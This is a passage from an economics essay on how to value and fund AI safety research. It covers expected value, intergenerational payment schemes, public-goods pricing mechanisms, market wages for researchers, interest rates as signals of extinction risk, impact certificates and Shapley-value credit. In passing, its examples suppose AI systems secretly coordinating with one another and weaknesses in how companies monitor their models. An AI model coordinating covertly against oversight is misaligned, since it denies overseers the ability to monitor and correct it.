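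Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by allowing a single authority to manage every other risk. This is a serious omission for AI safety work, because the same technology would create the danger this century and reduce it afterwards.

Even a small chance that the danger ends greatly raises the project's expected value. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the table's first row and otherwise expects a 5% risk in every century. The expected value is then about $1.2 trillion, of which $1 trillion comes from the unlikely case. The permanent danger would contribute more only if that chance were below about 0.2%. Thorstad's argument therefore affects the expected value less than the most likely value. Someone who distrusts decisions that depend on small chances of astronomical gains may still prefer the lower figure.

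### The extreme-sacrifice objection

Values this large have alarming consequences if a government acts on them. Valuing the project in the running example at $1 trillion would justify spending $125 on it for every person alive, though the average person would pay only about $1.60 for their own safety. A hundred such projects would cost $12,500 per person, nearly a year's average output, and together reduce the risk by only one in 10,000.

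Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. The argument was meant to show that governments should do more about catastrophes, but it implies that they should impose almost any sacrifice on the present generation to do so. Voters would remove a government that accepted the argument. Such a government might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might also pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave.

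Their alternative is to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add whatever people alive today would pay out of concern for the future. Some projects do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans would each give $5 a year for these, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. The Department of Justice set a precedent in US regulation when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

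Economists often exclude altruism of this kind because people who care about others' benefits also care about their costs, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people will receive the refuges without paying for them. That reply would fail if the present generation borrowed the money and left its descendants to repay it.

They also argue that stopping at this level would give up little safety, because projects partly duplicate one another. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point of risk. A monitoring network that halves the second would also remove half a point by itself, but only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer. If the best projects already pass a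 cost-benefit test, the expensive ones left over may add little.

This is a sensible limit on what a democracy can spend, but it doesn't measure the value to the unborn. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The present generation's willingness to pay might rise in the same way without anything changing for future people. The objection also doesn't apply to a philanthropist, who can spend more on the future than voters would and doesn't have to tax anyone.

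### Sending the bill forward

The sacrifice would be smaller if future people could pay for some of the safety. They can't sign a contract today, but because generations overlap, a young person can pay an old one and later collect from someone still younger. If each generation does this, people can help pay for safety provided by others they never meet.

In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, Rangel (2003) asks when selfish people would use such a chain to pay for investments that benefit only later generations. In the model, each person is young, then middle-aged, then old. The middle-aged decide how much to invest in the future and how much to pay the old in pensions. If investment is the only decision, they invest nothing, because no later generation can reward them.

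Pensions can reward people for investing in the future. Suppose each middle-aged person pays $100,000 towards the pensions of the old and later receives a pension worth $130,000 to them, a gain of $30,000. Now suppose the next generation will pay that pension only if the middle-aged also invested in the future. Each of them will then invest up to $30,000 to keep the arrangement. Rangel suggests that public pensions could support environmental protection in this way.

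The limit depends entirely on the pension. The middle-aged would invest at most $30,000 each, whether the investment was worth $50,000 or $50 billion to their descendants. The arrangement is also fragile, because generations could just as well settle into paying pensions and investing nothing. If the law guarantees pensions, nobody can threaten to withhold them. Rangel also saw little sign that voters connected pensions with the environment.

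The threat to withhold pensions could still work when extinction is at stake. If parents neglect safety and humanity survives by luck, their children will exist and can refuse to pay. But the threat can never make parents spend more on safety than their pensions are worth to them, which could be far less than the value of all later lives.

Broome and Foley propose a more direct method for climate change. They imagine that wind carries smog from factories on Windward Island to Leeward Island, and is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send any payment back. If the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can reduce the smog without a sacrifice by keeping some of the gifts as payment. In the same way, the present generation leaves its descendants roads, cities and unused natural resources along with a damaged atmosphere. It could build fewer roads and more wind farms without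 consuming any less, and its descendants could still be better off overall.

Governments could organise this through a World Climate Bank that sells very long-term bonds. The borrowing would raise interest rates and discourage some ordinary investment, and later taxpayers would help repay the debt. Broome and Foley admit this is unjust, because it resembles a victim paying an attacker to stop. They still support it because decades of negotiations have shown that the present generation will not accept a sacrifice.

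A government could pay for the running example in the same way, by spending $1 million less on roads and giving the money to the safety researchers. But the people who paid would mostly not be the ones who benefited. Out of a million possible worlds, humanity survives in 950,000 without the project and 950,001 with it. In the 950,000 worlds, people born after the danger has passed inherit slightly fewer roads and gain nothing, since they would have existed anyway. In the one additional world, people exist only because of the project. With climate change, by contrast, later generations give up some roads but get a cleaner atmosphere.

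One could say that every possible person accepts a small loss in exchange for a slightly better chance of existing. That treats them as if they could bargain before birth, which again raises the question of whether possible people have a willingness to pay.

Broome shows that the economic theory behind the climate proposal has the same gap. Economists call a change an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the original situation. When the two situations have different populations, the result depends on whose preferences count. Nearly everyone who would exist after survival would prefer it to extinction, so counting them makes the benefit enormous. If extinction happens, there are no later people, so only the preferences of people now alive count.

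Broome's solution is to compare the resources future people inherit rather than their preferences. Present people must do at least as well as before, and must leave their descendants resources at least as beneficial as they would otherwise have had. This works reasonably well for climate change, although Broome concedes that every future person could still end up worse off. It doesn't protect future people when the alternative is certain extinction. They would otherwise have inherited nothing, so the present generation could leave them almost nothing and still pass the test. Broome's theory also doesn't cover uncertain outcomes, so it gives no rule for sharing the cost of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk.

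The project is worth far more to people now alive than it costs, so they could pay for it themselves without leaving their descendants fewer roads, and still be better off. They would need to charge their descendants only if safety cost more than it was worth to the living.

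## Whether a market price could reflect the value

The other meaning of "true value" in the 2024 discussion was what a free market would pay AI safety researchers if it correctly counted the reduction in existential risk. This ideal market price would emerge if researchers could charge every beneficiary, present and future. The project in the running example has a social value of $13 billion, but its ideal market price could be lower. Social value is the most that buyers would pay, and a price also depends on what sellers would accept.

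### What the proposal leaves open

A market needs rules about who may charge whom. Researchers might charge everyone whose risk they reduce, or the law might give everyone a right not to face the risk. The total is nearly the same either way for a risk as small as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Under the second rule, an AI developer who added that much risk would owe people now alive about $13 billion, and would pay researchers up to that amount to remove the danger. Researchers could then sell to one customer with its own money at stake, rather than to eight billion people who each hope somebody else will pay.

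The price also depends on how much wealth belongs to people not yet born, who own nothing today. A lender could let them pay out of their later incomes, but if someone a century from now would pay $10 for the project, a lender charging 3% interest could advance only 52 cents. No lender offers anything like the 0.01% rate that gave the project a value of $1 trillion in Sempere's formula.

Future people could bid more if they owned part of today's wealth, for example through a trust that held land and shares for them. The price would depend on the size of the trust, and the market can't determine which size is fair, so somebody would have to decide before trading starts how much future people count.

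Finally, the price depends on how many teams can do the work. If only one team could carry out the project, it could ask for almost $13 billion. If any competent team could do a similar project for $1 million, competition would push the price down to $1 million. The world could then buy 50,000 such projects for $50 billion and remove the entire 5% risk.

### A separate price for each person

In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described how people might buy a public good together. Each person pays a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to them. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount.

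Suppose the village of 100 households that can buy street lamps at $1,000 each has 50 richer households and 50 poorer ones.

| | First lamp | Second lamp | Third lamp | Price charged per lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each richer household | $30 | $18 | $7.50 | $15 |
| Value to each poorer household | $10 | $6 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Total for the village | $2,000 | $1,200 | $500 | $1,000 |

At these prices, every household wants exactly two lamps, and their payments cover the cost. (The prices are slightly below the value of the second lamp because nobody can buy a fraction of a lamp.) If everyone paid $10 per lamp instead, the richer households would want two and the poorer ones only one.

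For the project in the running example, an American would pay up to $10 and a person with the world's average income about $1.60. Lindahl prices for safety would be in roughly the same proportion but far lower at first, because safety currently costs much less than it is worth. People would therefore ask for more of it, and researchers would turn to harder and more expensive ways to reduce the risk. People would stop buying more when the next cut in risk cost as much as it was worth to everyone together, which is Samuelson's condition.

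### Why people would understate their benefit

Lindahl prices require knowing how much each person benefits, and people who expect to pay according to their answer have a reason to give a low one. A richer household that pretended to be a poorer one would save $20 on two lamps, and the village would probably still buy both. With eight billion people, one person's answer has practically no effect on how much safety the world buys, so each person does best by claiming to want none. If the answers didn't affect what people paid, those who wanted more safety could exaggerate.

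In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to remove the reward for lying. Suppose three households are deciding whether to buy a shared lamp for $900, with each paying $300. The lamp is worth $500 to the first household, $250 to the second and $200 to the third. The total is $950, so they buy it. Without the first household's answer they would not have bought it, because the other two lose $50 and $100. On top of its share, the first household must pay a tax of $150, equal to the loss its answer imposes on the others.

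That household still comes out $50 ahead, and reporting its true value is its best choice whatever the others report. Exaggerating would not have changed its tax, and if it had claimed less than $450, it would have lost the lamp and its $50 gain.

The method has several weaknesses. The second and third households pay more for the lamp than it is worth to them, so participation has to be compulsory. The village can't hand the tax back to the people whose answers determine it, because that would give them a reason to lie again. Two households can also cheat together by each claiming that the lamp is worth $10,000. The village would then buy the lamp even if one of them dropped out, so neither pays the tax.

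For a safety project with eight billion beneficiaries, almost nobody's answer would change the decision. People would have no reason to lie, but they would also have no reason to think carefully about their answers. A trustee could answer for people not yet born, but the method would then reveal only what the trustee believed.

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, uses people's donations instead of their answers to questions. An organiser adds up the square roots of the donations, squares the total and pays the project that amount, using a central fund to cover whatever the donations don't. A project gets $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each.

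When 100 people have given $1 each, another cent from any of them brings the project about $1 more. Each person therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a cent to them. That extra dollar is then worth a dollar to the 100 people combined, which again satisfies Samuelson's condition.

Quadratic funding depends on someone supplying the matching fund. If everyone in the world gave the same amount to the $1 million project, their contributions would need to total only an eightieth of a cent, and the matching fund would pay the rest. A rich donor or a government can therefore use quadratic funding to decide how to divide its money, but the scheme doesn't collect that money from the beneficiaries. It is also easy to cheat, since one person can turn $100 into $10,000 by spreading it over 100 false identities.

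All these methods reveal only what people think a benefit is worth to them. NBER's *Misperceiving the Mortality Reduction Benefits of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a survey of Americans in February and March 2021, when vaccines were just becoming widely available. The researchers asked whether people would pay a randomly chosen price, between $50 and $1,000, to get a vaccine four months early. The answers implied that a first dose was worth about 2% of the amount calculated from the value of a statistical life. These people had no reason to bargain, and the danger was familiar after a year of the pandemic. Their answers about a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk would probably be no more reliable.

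### What a perfect market would pay a researcher

Even if the world could charge every beneficiary correctly, the market would pay each researcher only what one more researcher adds. As more people join the field, they take on less promising problems or duplicate one another's work, so the pay falls.

Suppose an additional researcher is worth $10 billion a year divided by the number of researchers already at work. People with the right skills can earn $200,000 a year elsewhere.

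| Researchers | Pay for each | Total pay | Yearly value added by all after the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $10 billion | $0 |
| 2,000 | $5 million | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $10 billion | $23 billion |
| 50,000 | $200,000 | $10 billion | $39 billion |

At first there are only 1,000 safety researchers, and buyers compete for them until each earns $10 million a year. That pay attracts engineers and scientists from other fields until there are 50,000 researchers and safety work pays no better than their other options. The world is then $39 billion a year better off than it was with 1,000 researchers, but total wages are still $10 billion a year. As with water, the price is low because the supply is plentiful, so the low price isn't evidence that the work is unimportant.

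Alexander's safety researcher, whom foundations might value at $10 million a year, is like someone in the first row. Astral Codex Ten attributes this valuation to the field having a lot of money and few excellent researchers. If a training programme could produce an equally good researcher for $1 million a year, the foundations would have no reason to value the original one at more than that, even though the research would be the same.

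A perfect market with enough equally good researchers would also pay an ordinary salary, so the researcher's six-figure salary doesn't prove that the market pays the wrong price. Better evidence of failure is that excellent researchers are scarce and the foundations still don't compete for them. If they did, Alexander says, they might have to pay this person more than ten times as much for the same work. A perfect market would pay that much only until enough other researchers were as good. But someone who did the work of 20 ordinary researchers could still earn 20 times ordinary pay, or $4 million in the last row, because newcomers could not easily replace them.

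Companies compete for researchers who can make AI more capable because they can sell access to better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Sempere's model of the AI safety community assumes a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year. Nobody can sell a lower risk of extinction to the eight billion people who would benefit from it.

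High pay at the companies also makes safety work more expensive, since many people can do either job. If researchers in the example could earn $1 million elsewhere, the field would stop growing at 10,000 researchers instead of 50,000. The ideal market would then pay five times as much for each researcher and buy much less safety.

### How much innovators keep

Even inventors, who have the patents and paying customers that most safety researchers lack, receive only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept about 2.2% of their innovations' value to society, counting only profits above a normal return on investment.

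Suppose a new method lowers the cost of making a product from $100 to $90. If the inventor can keep 7% of the saving at first, the price falls to $90.70. The inventor earns 70 cents on each sale and customers save $9.30. Competitors then copy the method or find a better one, so the inventor's profit shrinks by about 20% a year.

Nordhaus estimated the 7% by comparing profits in American business, excluding farming, with productivity growth. He could not estimate from the data how fast profits disappear, so he assumed the 20% based on how long companies keep renewing their patents. With different assumptions, the final share ranges from 1.3% to 3.3%. The calculation also compares American profits with American productivity, although some of the productivity came from foreign inventions and some American inventions made money abroad.

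If the safety researchers in the running example could keep 2.2% of the project's $13 billion value, they would make about $290 million on top of their costs. This is roughly what an ordinary market for inventions might pay, and it is far below the project's social value, though 290 times its cost.

COVID-19 vaccines show the same gap for a product that protected people from death. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much the world would gain from the capacity to produce different numbers of vaccine courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs. It assumed that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm each month. The last column below divides the gain from each additional billion courses by a billion.

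| Courses per year | Total benefit | Benefit per course from the last billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10,500 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4,500 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2,400 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1,400 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $900 |

With capacity for 3 billion courses, the average benefit was $5,800 per course. Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for another billion would have been worth less, $576 to $989 per course, partly because new factories would take months to open. This marginal benefit is the figure to compare with a market price, and governments were paying only $6 to $40 per course.

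The contracts help explain the difference. A manufacturer that sells a fixed number of vaccine courses at a fixed price earns the same revenue whether it delivers them quickly or slowly. It can save money by building a smaller factory, even though each month of delay costs the world a trillion dollars. Castillo and colleagues therefore urged governments to pay for factory capacity as well as for vaccines.

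*Calculating private and social returns to COVID-19 vaccine innovation* (Fink, 2022) found an even larger gap. It assumed that manufacturers would vaccinate 5.9 billion people at an average price of $22.10 each, which would leave the manufacturers about $80 billion after production costs. The benefit to society would be $70.5 trillion (about $12,000 per vaccinated person), or 887 times as much.

Fink calls the calculation an informed thought experiment and assumes that the pandemic would have lasted three years without vaccines. More than a third of the benefit comes from preventing long-lasting symptoms, which Fink had to value using research on workplace injuries. Without that part, the benefit would still be more than 500 times what the manufacturers kept.

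The price was also below what many people would have paid for their own protection. Costa-Font, Rudisill and colleagues (2021), in *Social vs market value*, found that in July 2020 people in the United States, Britain, Spain and Italy were willing to pay $100 to $200 for this protection. So a vaccine could have a price of $22, a private value of $100 or more and a social value in the thousands. Investors who guess a safety project's worth from the prices of successful products would see only the smallest of these numbers.

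### Interest rates and the chance of extinction

Interest rates might contain information about existential risk, even though no market trades basis points of it. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect advanced AI soon should save less, whether they think it will make them rich or kill them, because they would have little or no use for the savings in either case. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest to persuade people to lend.

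A common simple model adds these effects together:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + yearly growth in income

The formula assumes logarithmic utility and gives the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no danger, the rate is 3%. If lenders think there is a 2% chance each year that everybody will die, they will want about 2 percentage points more, for a rate of 5%. If they instead expect no danger and think AI will raise growth to 30%, the rate should be 31%.

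Because interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades or financial markets were badly wrong. In a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they found that higher real interest rates had tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and they found a similar link in forecasts for 89 countries.

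One objection is that investors have little reason to correct a mistaken interest rate. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on the early arrival of advanced AI ties up money until the winner is either dead or so rich that the money has little value to them. An investor who expects advanced AI soon would instead spend more now, but no one person can spend enough to move interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

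AI could also lower interest rates, because people who are unsure how they will fare may save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that "economic growth" is not a single thing, so its connection with interest rates is less clear than the formula suggests.

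Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured changes in American bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay, around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that the average release either lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 percentage points or made them expect slower growth. Under the first explanation, the estimated yearly chance would have fallen by a total of 3 percentage points over the 15 releases, which seems too much unless investors began with a very high estimate or raised it again between releases.

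The extreme outcomes in this model include both extinction and an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything. Andrews and Farboodi show that we can't tell the two apart from interest rates, because extra money is useless in both. They also can't rule out that something other than AI moved yields around the release dates.

Interest rates have since risen. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, not expected inflation. There are more ordinary explanations for this than investors starting to expect transformative AI or extinction. In *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, Wolfers (2026) points to about $500 billion of borrowing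 for AI data centres this year, a US government deficit of about 6% of GDP, and wars that may lead to more military spending.

*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes high long-term interest rates mostly to the deficit. AI shares fell in early November because investors feared tighter regulation of data centres, but the interest rate on ten-year loans starting in ten years did not fall. If hopes or fears about AI had been holding that rate up, it should have fallen too. This evidence is weak because it covers only one week.

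Even if the simple formula were right, these rates could reveal only very large dangers. A 50% risk of extinction over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to the interest rate, so a real rate of 2.92% suggests that investors don't expect a risk that large. The 5% risk in the running example, spread over ten years, would add only about half a point. The real ten-year yield rose by more than half that much in ten days in November, from 2.63% to 2.92%.

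The project in the running example would lower the interest rate by about 0.00001 percentage points, which is too little to measure. Interest rates also could not show what the project was worth, because at best they reflect how likely investors think extinction is, not how much investors would pay to prevent it or whether a particular team of researchers succeeded.

### Would competing retro funders set a fair price?

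In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggested having enough retro funders that they converge on a market price. If the credit for curing malaria in an entire country cost $1, Alexander would offer $2 to be able to brag about it. If it cost $100 billion, nobody would buy it, because the money could do more good elsewhere. The price should settle somewhere in between, and investors could learn to predict it.

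The price would settle near what the certificate is worth to the funders, not its social value. Suppose three funders value the certificate for the safety project at $12 million, $10 million and $1 million. If they bid against one another, the first would win at just over $10 million. No funder would offer the social value of $13 billion, since none can charge the eight billion people who benefit. Competition would make payments more predictable, which matters to investors, but it would not produce the ideal market price.

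Funders also have less reason to compete than Alexander's example implies, since the bidding war depends on them wanting the credit for themselves. By the time the certificate goes on sale, the work has already made everyone safer, and buying the certificate doesn't make the buyer any safer. A funder who only wants investors to be rewarded should be pleased when someone else pays. Rewarding investors is therefore a public good for funders, and each can hope that another will pay.

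Alexander worried mainly that funders in the effective altruism movement know one another and have such similar values that the result "would probably feel collusive" even without an agreement. If the first two funders in the example decided not to bid against each other, one of them could buy the certificate for just over $1 million instead of $10 million. If all three cooperated, they could offer even less than the investor had spent. The investor would have to accept, because they could not undo the research or sell it to anybody else. But investors who expected this would not pay for the next project.

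AI safety funding is concentrated enough to make this a realistic concern. Coefficient Giving expected to provide about $1 billion of the field's $1.85 billion in 2026. The other large funders could compete with it, but a donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement may prefer to fund work that Coefficient has not funded.

Buterin proposed a partial remedy, which Alexander describes as a funding floor. A retro funder announces that it values a project at, say, $5 million, and must buy any share offered at that price while the valuation stands. Someone with a tenth of the certificates can then sell them for $500,000 without negotiating. This prevents a funder from playing small investors off against one another, but the funder still chooses the valuation and could announce $500,000 for the whole project instead of $5 million.

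## Judging the value of a catastrophe that did not happen

Before a retro funder can announce a valuation, it has to judge how much good the project did. For a malaria project in Senegal this is fairly easy, because the funder can count cases before and after the project and compare them with those in neighbouring countries. Hindsight helps much less with safety research. Nobody will be left to pay if humanity goes extinct, and survival is weak evidence that the research helped, because humanity would most likely have survived anyway.

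Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the project in the running example cut the risk from 5% to 4.9999% and that it did nothing. If humanity then survives, the funder's confidence that the project worked should rise only from 50% to 50.00003%, because survival was almost as likely if the project did nothing. Even if the project worked as planned, the chance that humanity survived because of it is about one in 950,000.

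Some people have suggested making payments depend on survival anyway. *Retroactive funding for alignment*, by a founder of the marketplace Impact Markets, mentions paying out if humanity survives another year, or survives the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most human work. The founders tried for about two years to start something like this, but found no retro funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The incentive would have been tiny in any case. If the investor in the running example receives $1 million if humanity survives, the project raises the chance of that payment by one in a million, which adds $1 to the expected payment.

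### What a funder can learn later

A funder can only revise its estimate of how much the work lowered the risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rules out randomised trials, because nobody can run several worlds with a different safety strategy in each. Some programmes allow a partial test. For example, an evaluator could compare people who were barely accepted for a safety fellowship with those who barely missed out. The evaluator would learn whether the fellowship helped their careers, but not whether the work they went on to do made anyone safer.

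The alternative is to break the path from the work to a safer world into steps and guess the probability of each. Sempere (2022) did this for GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Sempere guessed a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the company that builds it. If all three happen, Sempere guessed, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

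Sempere calculated that GovAI lowers existential risk by 8.1 basis points. The inputs give 16.2, but Sempere also multiplied by the original 50%, which the 5-point improvement already takes into account. When Sempere replaced the single guesses with ranges, the answer rose to 52 basis points. The most important input is the 5-point improvement, which Sempere based mostly on one promising sign, that GovAI's Allan Dafoe held a senior strategy job at DeepMind.

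Later events will show whether some of these steps happened. If a company in California builds the first AGI, this particular path will have had no effect. But nobody will ever observe the 5-point improvement, even if DeepMind builds AGI in Britain and all goes well.

*How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) makes a similar point about research on aligning superintelligent AI. Whether research works is a better guide to its quality than what people think of it, but nobody can test whether it works on systems that don't exist yet. Funders therefore have to rely on the opinions of respected researchers, who mostly owe their own reputations to the opinions of other researchers.

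### What people knew then and what they know now

A funder that revises its estimate of a project's value has to choose between two expected values. The early value is based on what people knew when the project began, and the late value is based on what they know when the funder pays.

Suppose a team spends $1 million on a safeguard against AI systems secretly coordinating with one another. At the start, well-informed people think there is a 10% chance the danger is real. If it is, the safeguard will lower extinction risk by one in 100,000. The early value is a reduction of one in a million, which is worth $1 million to a funder who pays $100 million per basis point. Five years later, experiments show that the danger was never real. The late value is now zero, although the team did everything it promised. If the experiments had shown the danger was real, the late value would have been $10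 million.

Both standards pay $1 million on average, but under the late standard the investor has a 90% chance of losing everything. That risk encourages investors to fund the right safeguards if they can tell which dangers are real. If nobody can tell, the late standard only adds risk, and investors will demand extra pay for bearing it. It also seems unfair to people who took a sensible precaution, since a smoke alarm is worth buying even if the house never catches fire.

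The early standard avoids this risk, but the funder has to reconstruct what people knew several years ago, which is the kind of forecasting that retrospective payment was supposed to leave to investors. Hindsight also distorts the reconstruction. If the danger turned out to be real, the funder may feel that a sensible person would have put its probability at 50%, and so calculate an early value of $5 million instead of $1 million. This is partly why Sempere asked the researchers in the 2022 experiment for late values.

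### Why paying only for success rewards gambles

The late standard has a more serious problem when a project could do harm. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supposes that the $1 million malaria project still does $5 million of good but also has a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. On average, the project does $20 million more harm than good, so a charity would refuse to fund it. An investor who cared only about money would fund it, because there is a 75% chance that the cure works safely and foundations pay $5 million for the certificates. Otherwise nobody buys them, and the investor loses only the original $1 million. The investor would therefore receive an average of $3.75 million for spending $1 million.

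*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2022) explains that this happens because a certificate's price can't fall below zero. Certificates for a disastrous project are worth nothing, the same as those for a useless one. Even if everybody agrees that a project is harmful on average, investors may pay a high price for its certificates because it might turn out well.

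Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on risks that people create, such as those from AI and engineered pathogens. A well-meant project can spread dangerous information, speed up AI development or intensify the race between AI companies. In Alexander's example, the foundations can see the cancer. But if a safety project raises extinction risk by one in a million and humanity survives, the world looks the same as if the project had lowered the risk, so a funder could easily pay for the harm by mistake.

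Alexander considers the objection that ordinary business has the same flaw. A company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Alexander answers that charities are trying to improve the world and should hold themselves to a higher standard. Denis Drescher, replying for the Impact Markets team, compares the marketplace to prize contests, which also reward results without punishing failures and don't seem to cause catastrophes regularly.

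Ofer and Cotton-Barratt accept that ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one enthusiastic funder. They think a market makes this weakness worse because investors can profit from luck as well as from funders' disagreements. Careful funders can't correct the price, because it depends on the most any future buyer will pay. Drescher doubted that many investors would risk large sums on a reckless buyer who might never appear.

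### Remedies and what they cost

One proposed remedy is to pay the lower of the early value and the late value. Alexander's project has an early value of minus $20 million, so it would earn nothing even if the cure worked. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that enough funders would follow this rule, because it is simpler to buy whatever seems to have done good. Hindsight would also make a lucky gamble look like a reasonable bet.

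The rule also underpays good projects. The safeguard against secret coordination has an early value of $1 million, so it would earn $1 million if the danger proved real and nothing if it didn't. Its average payment would be only $100,000, though it cost $1 million. A funder could avoid this by using the early value only to exclude harmful projects and paying the late value for the rest. But investors would still prefer the riskier of two acceptable projects, because they would keep the gains and bear none of the harm.

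Commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post suggested making investors pay for harm, for example by leaving a deposit that the funder destroys if the project turns out badly. For Alexander's project, the deposit would have to exceed $11 million, because a 25% chance of losing that much cancels the investor's expected profit of $2.75 million. Few people could lock up $11 million to back a $1 million project, and large deposits would discourage good but risky work. Setting each deposit would also require someone to predict how much harm the project might do.

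Insurance would leave that prediction to insurers. The project would buy a policy covering any harm that a trusted board of evaluators later found. A fair premium for Alexander's project would be $25 million, so nobody would start it, while a harmless project would pay almost nothing. But no insurer can pay out after extinction, and destroying a deposit does not punish investors who are dead. Both schemes also depend on someone recognising the harm, which is unlikely if a project slightly raised a risk that never led to disaster.

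Betting against bad projects doesn't work. If a harmful project's certificates have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today. Anyone who bets on a lower price because the project is harmful will lose money on average.

The marketplace's owners can also intervene. Drescher said the Impact Markets team could delete certificates, cap their value, limit how often investors resold them and shut down the site. A cap of $1.33 million would remove the profit from Alexander's project, since a 75% chance of that sum is worth $1 million. But a harmless $1 million project with a 25% chance of success needs a payment of at least $4 million, so the same cap would stop investors from funding it. Deleting individual certificates is more precise, but Alexander notes that the people in charge would then have to judge projects well. He thinks it may at least be easier to see that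 a project could do harm than to predict whether it will succeed.

### Dividing the credit

Even if a funder knows how much several people achieved together, it still has to decide how much each contributed. A common measure is counterfactual impact, the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that person.

Suppose an audit team finds a weakness in how AI companies monitor their models, and a repair team fixes it. Together they lower extinction risk by one in a million, which is worth $1 million to the funder. Neither team would have lowered the risk without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. If the funder paid each team for its counterfactual impact, it would spend $2 million on a risk reduction worth $1 million.

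*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends an alternative from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If the audit team joins first, it adds nothing, and if it joins after the repair team, it adds $1 million. Its Shapley value is therefore $500,000. The repair team's is the same, and the two add up to the $1 million total, as Shapley values always do.

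| What the teams could have done alone | Counterfactual impact (audit, repair) | Sum | Shapley value (audit, repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither could do anything | $1 million, $1 million | $2 million | $500,000, $500,000 |
| Either could do everything | $0, $0 | $0 | $500,000, $500,000 |
| Audit could do $400,000 of good, repair nothing | $1 million, $600,000 | $1.6 million | $700,000, $300,000 |

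Sempere illustrates the middle row with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. If one of them had not invented it, the world would still have had it from the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact.

Counterfactual credit can also lead people to choose the wrong projects. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. If they maximize counterfactual credit, they will choose the joint project, where each can claim all 15 units. The world then gets 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each would receive only 7.5 units for the joint project, so they would choose the separate projects.

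The choice between early and late value matters here too. Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of developing the same vaccine, which is worth $8 million. At the start, each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its early counterfactual impact is $1 million. If all three succeed, the late counterfactual impact of each is zero. A funder who paid for late counterfactual impact would give them nothing, and laboratories that expected this might not start. Shapley values would give each laboratory a third of the $8 million.

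But Shapley values can reward wasteful duplication. Suppose the audit team has already begun work that will be enough by itself to prevent the catastrophe, and the repair team spends $400,000 duplicating that work. The repair team will still collect $500,000, though it added nothing.

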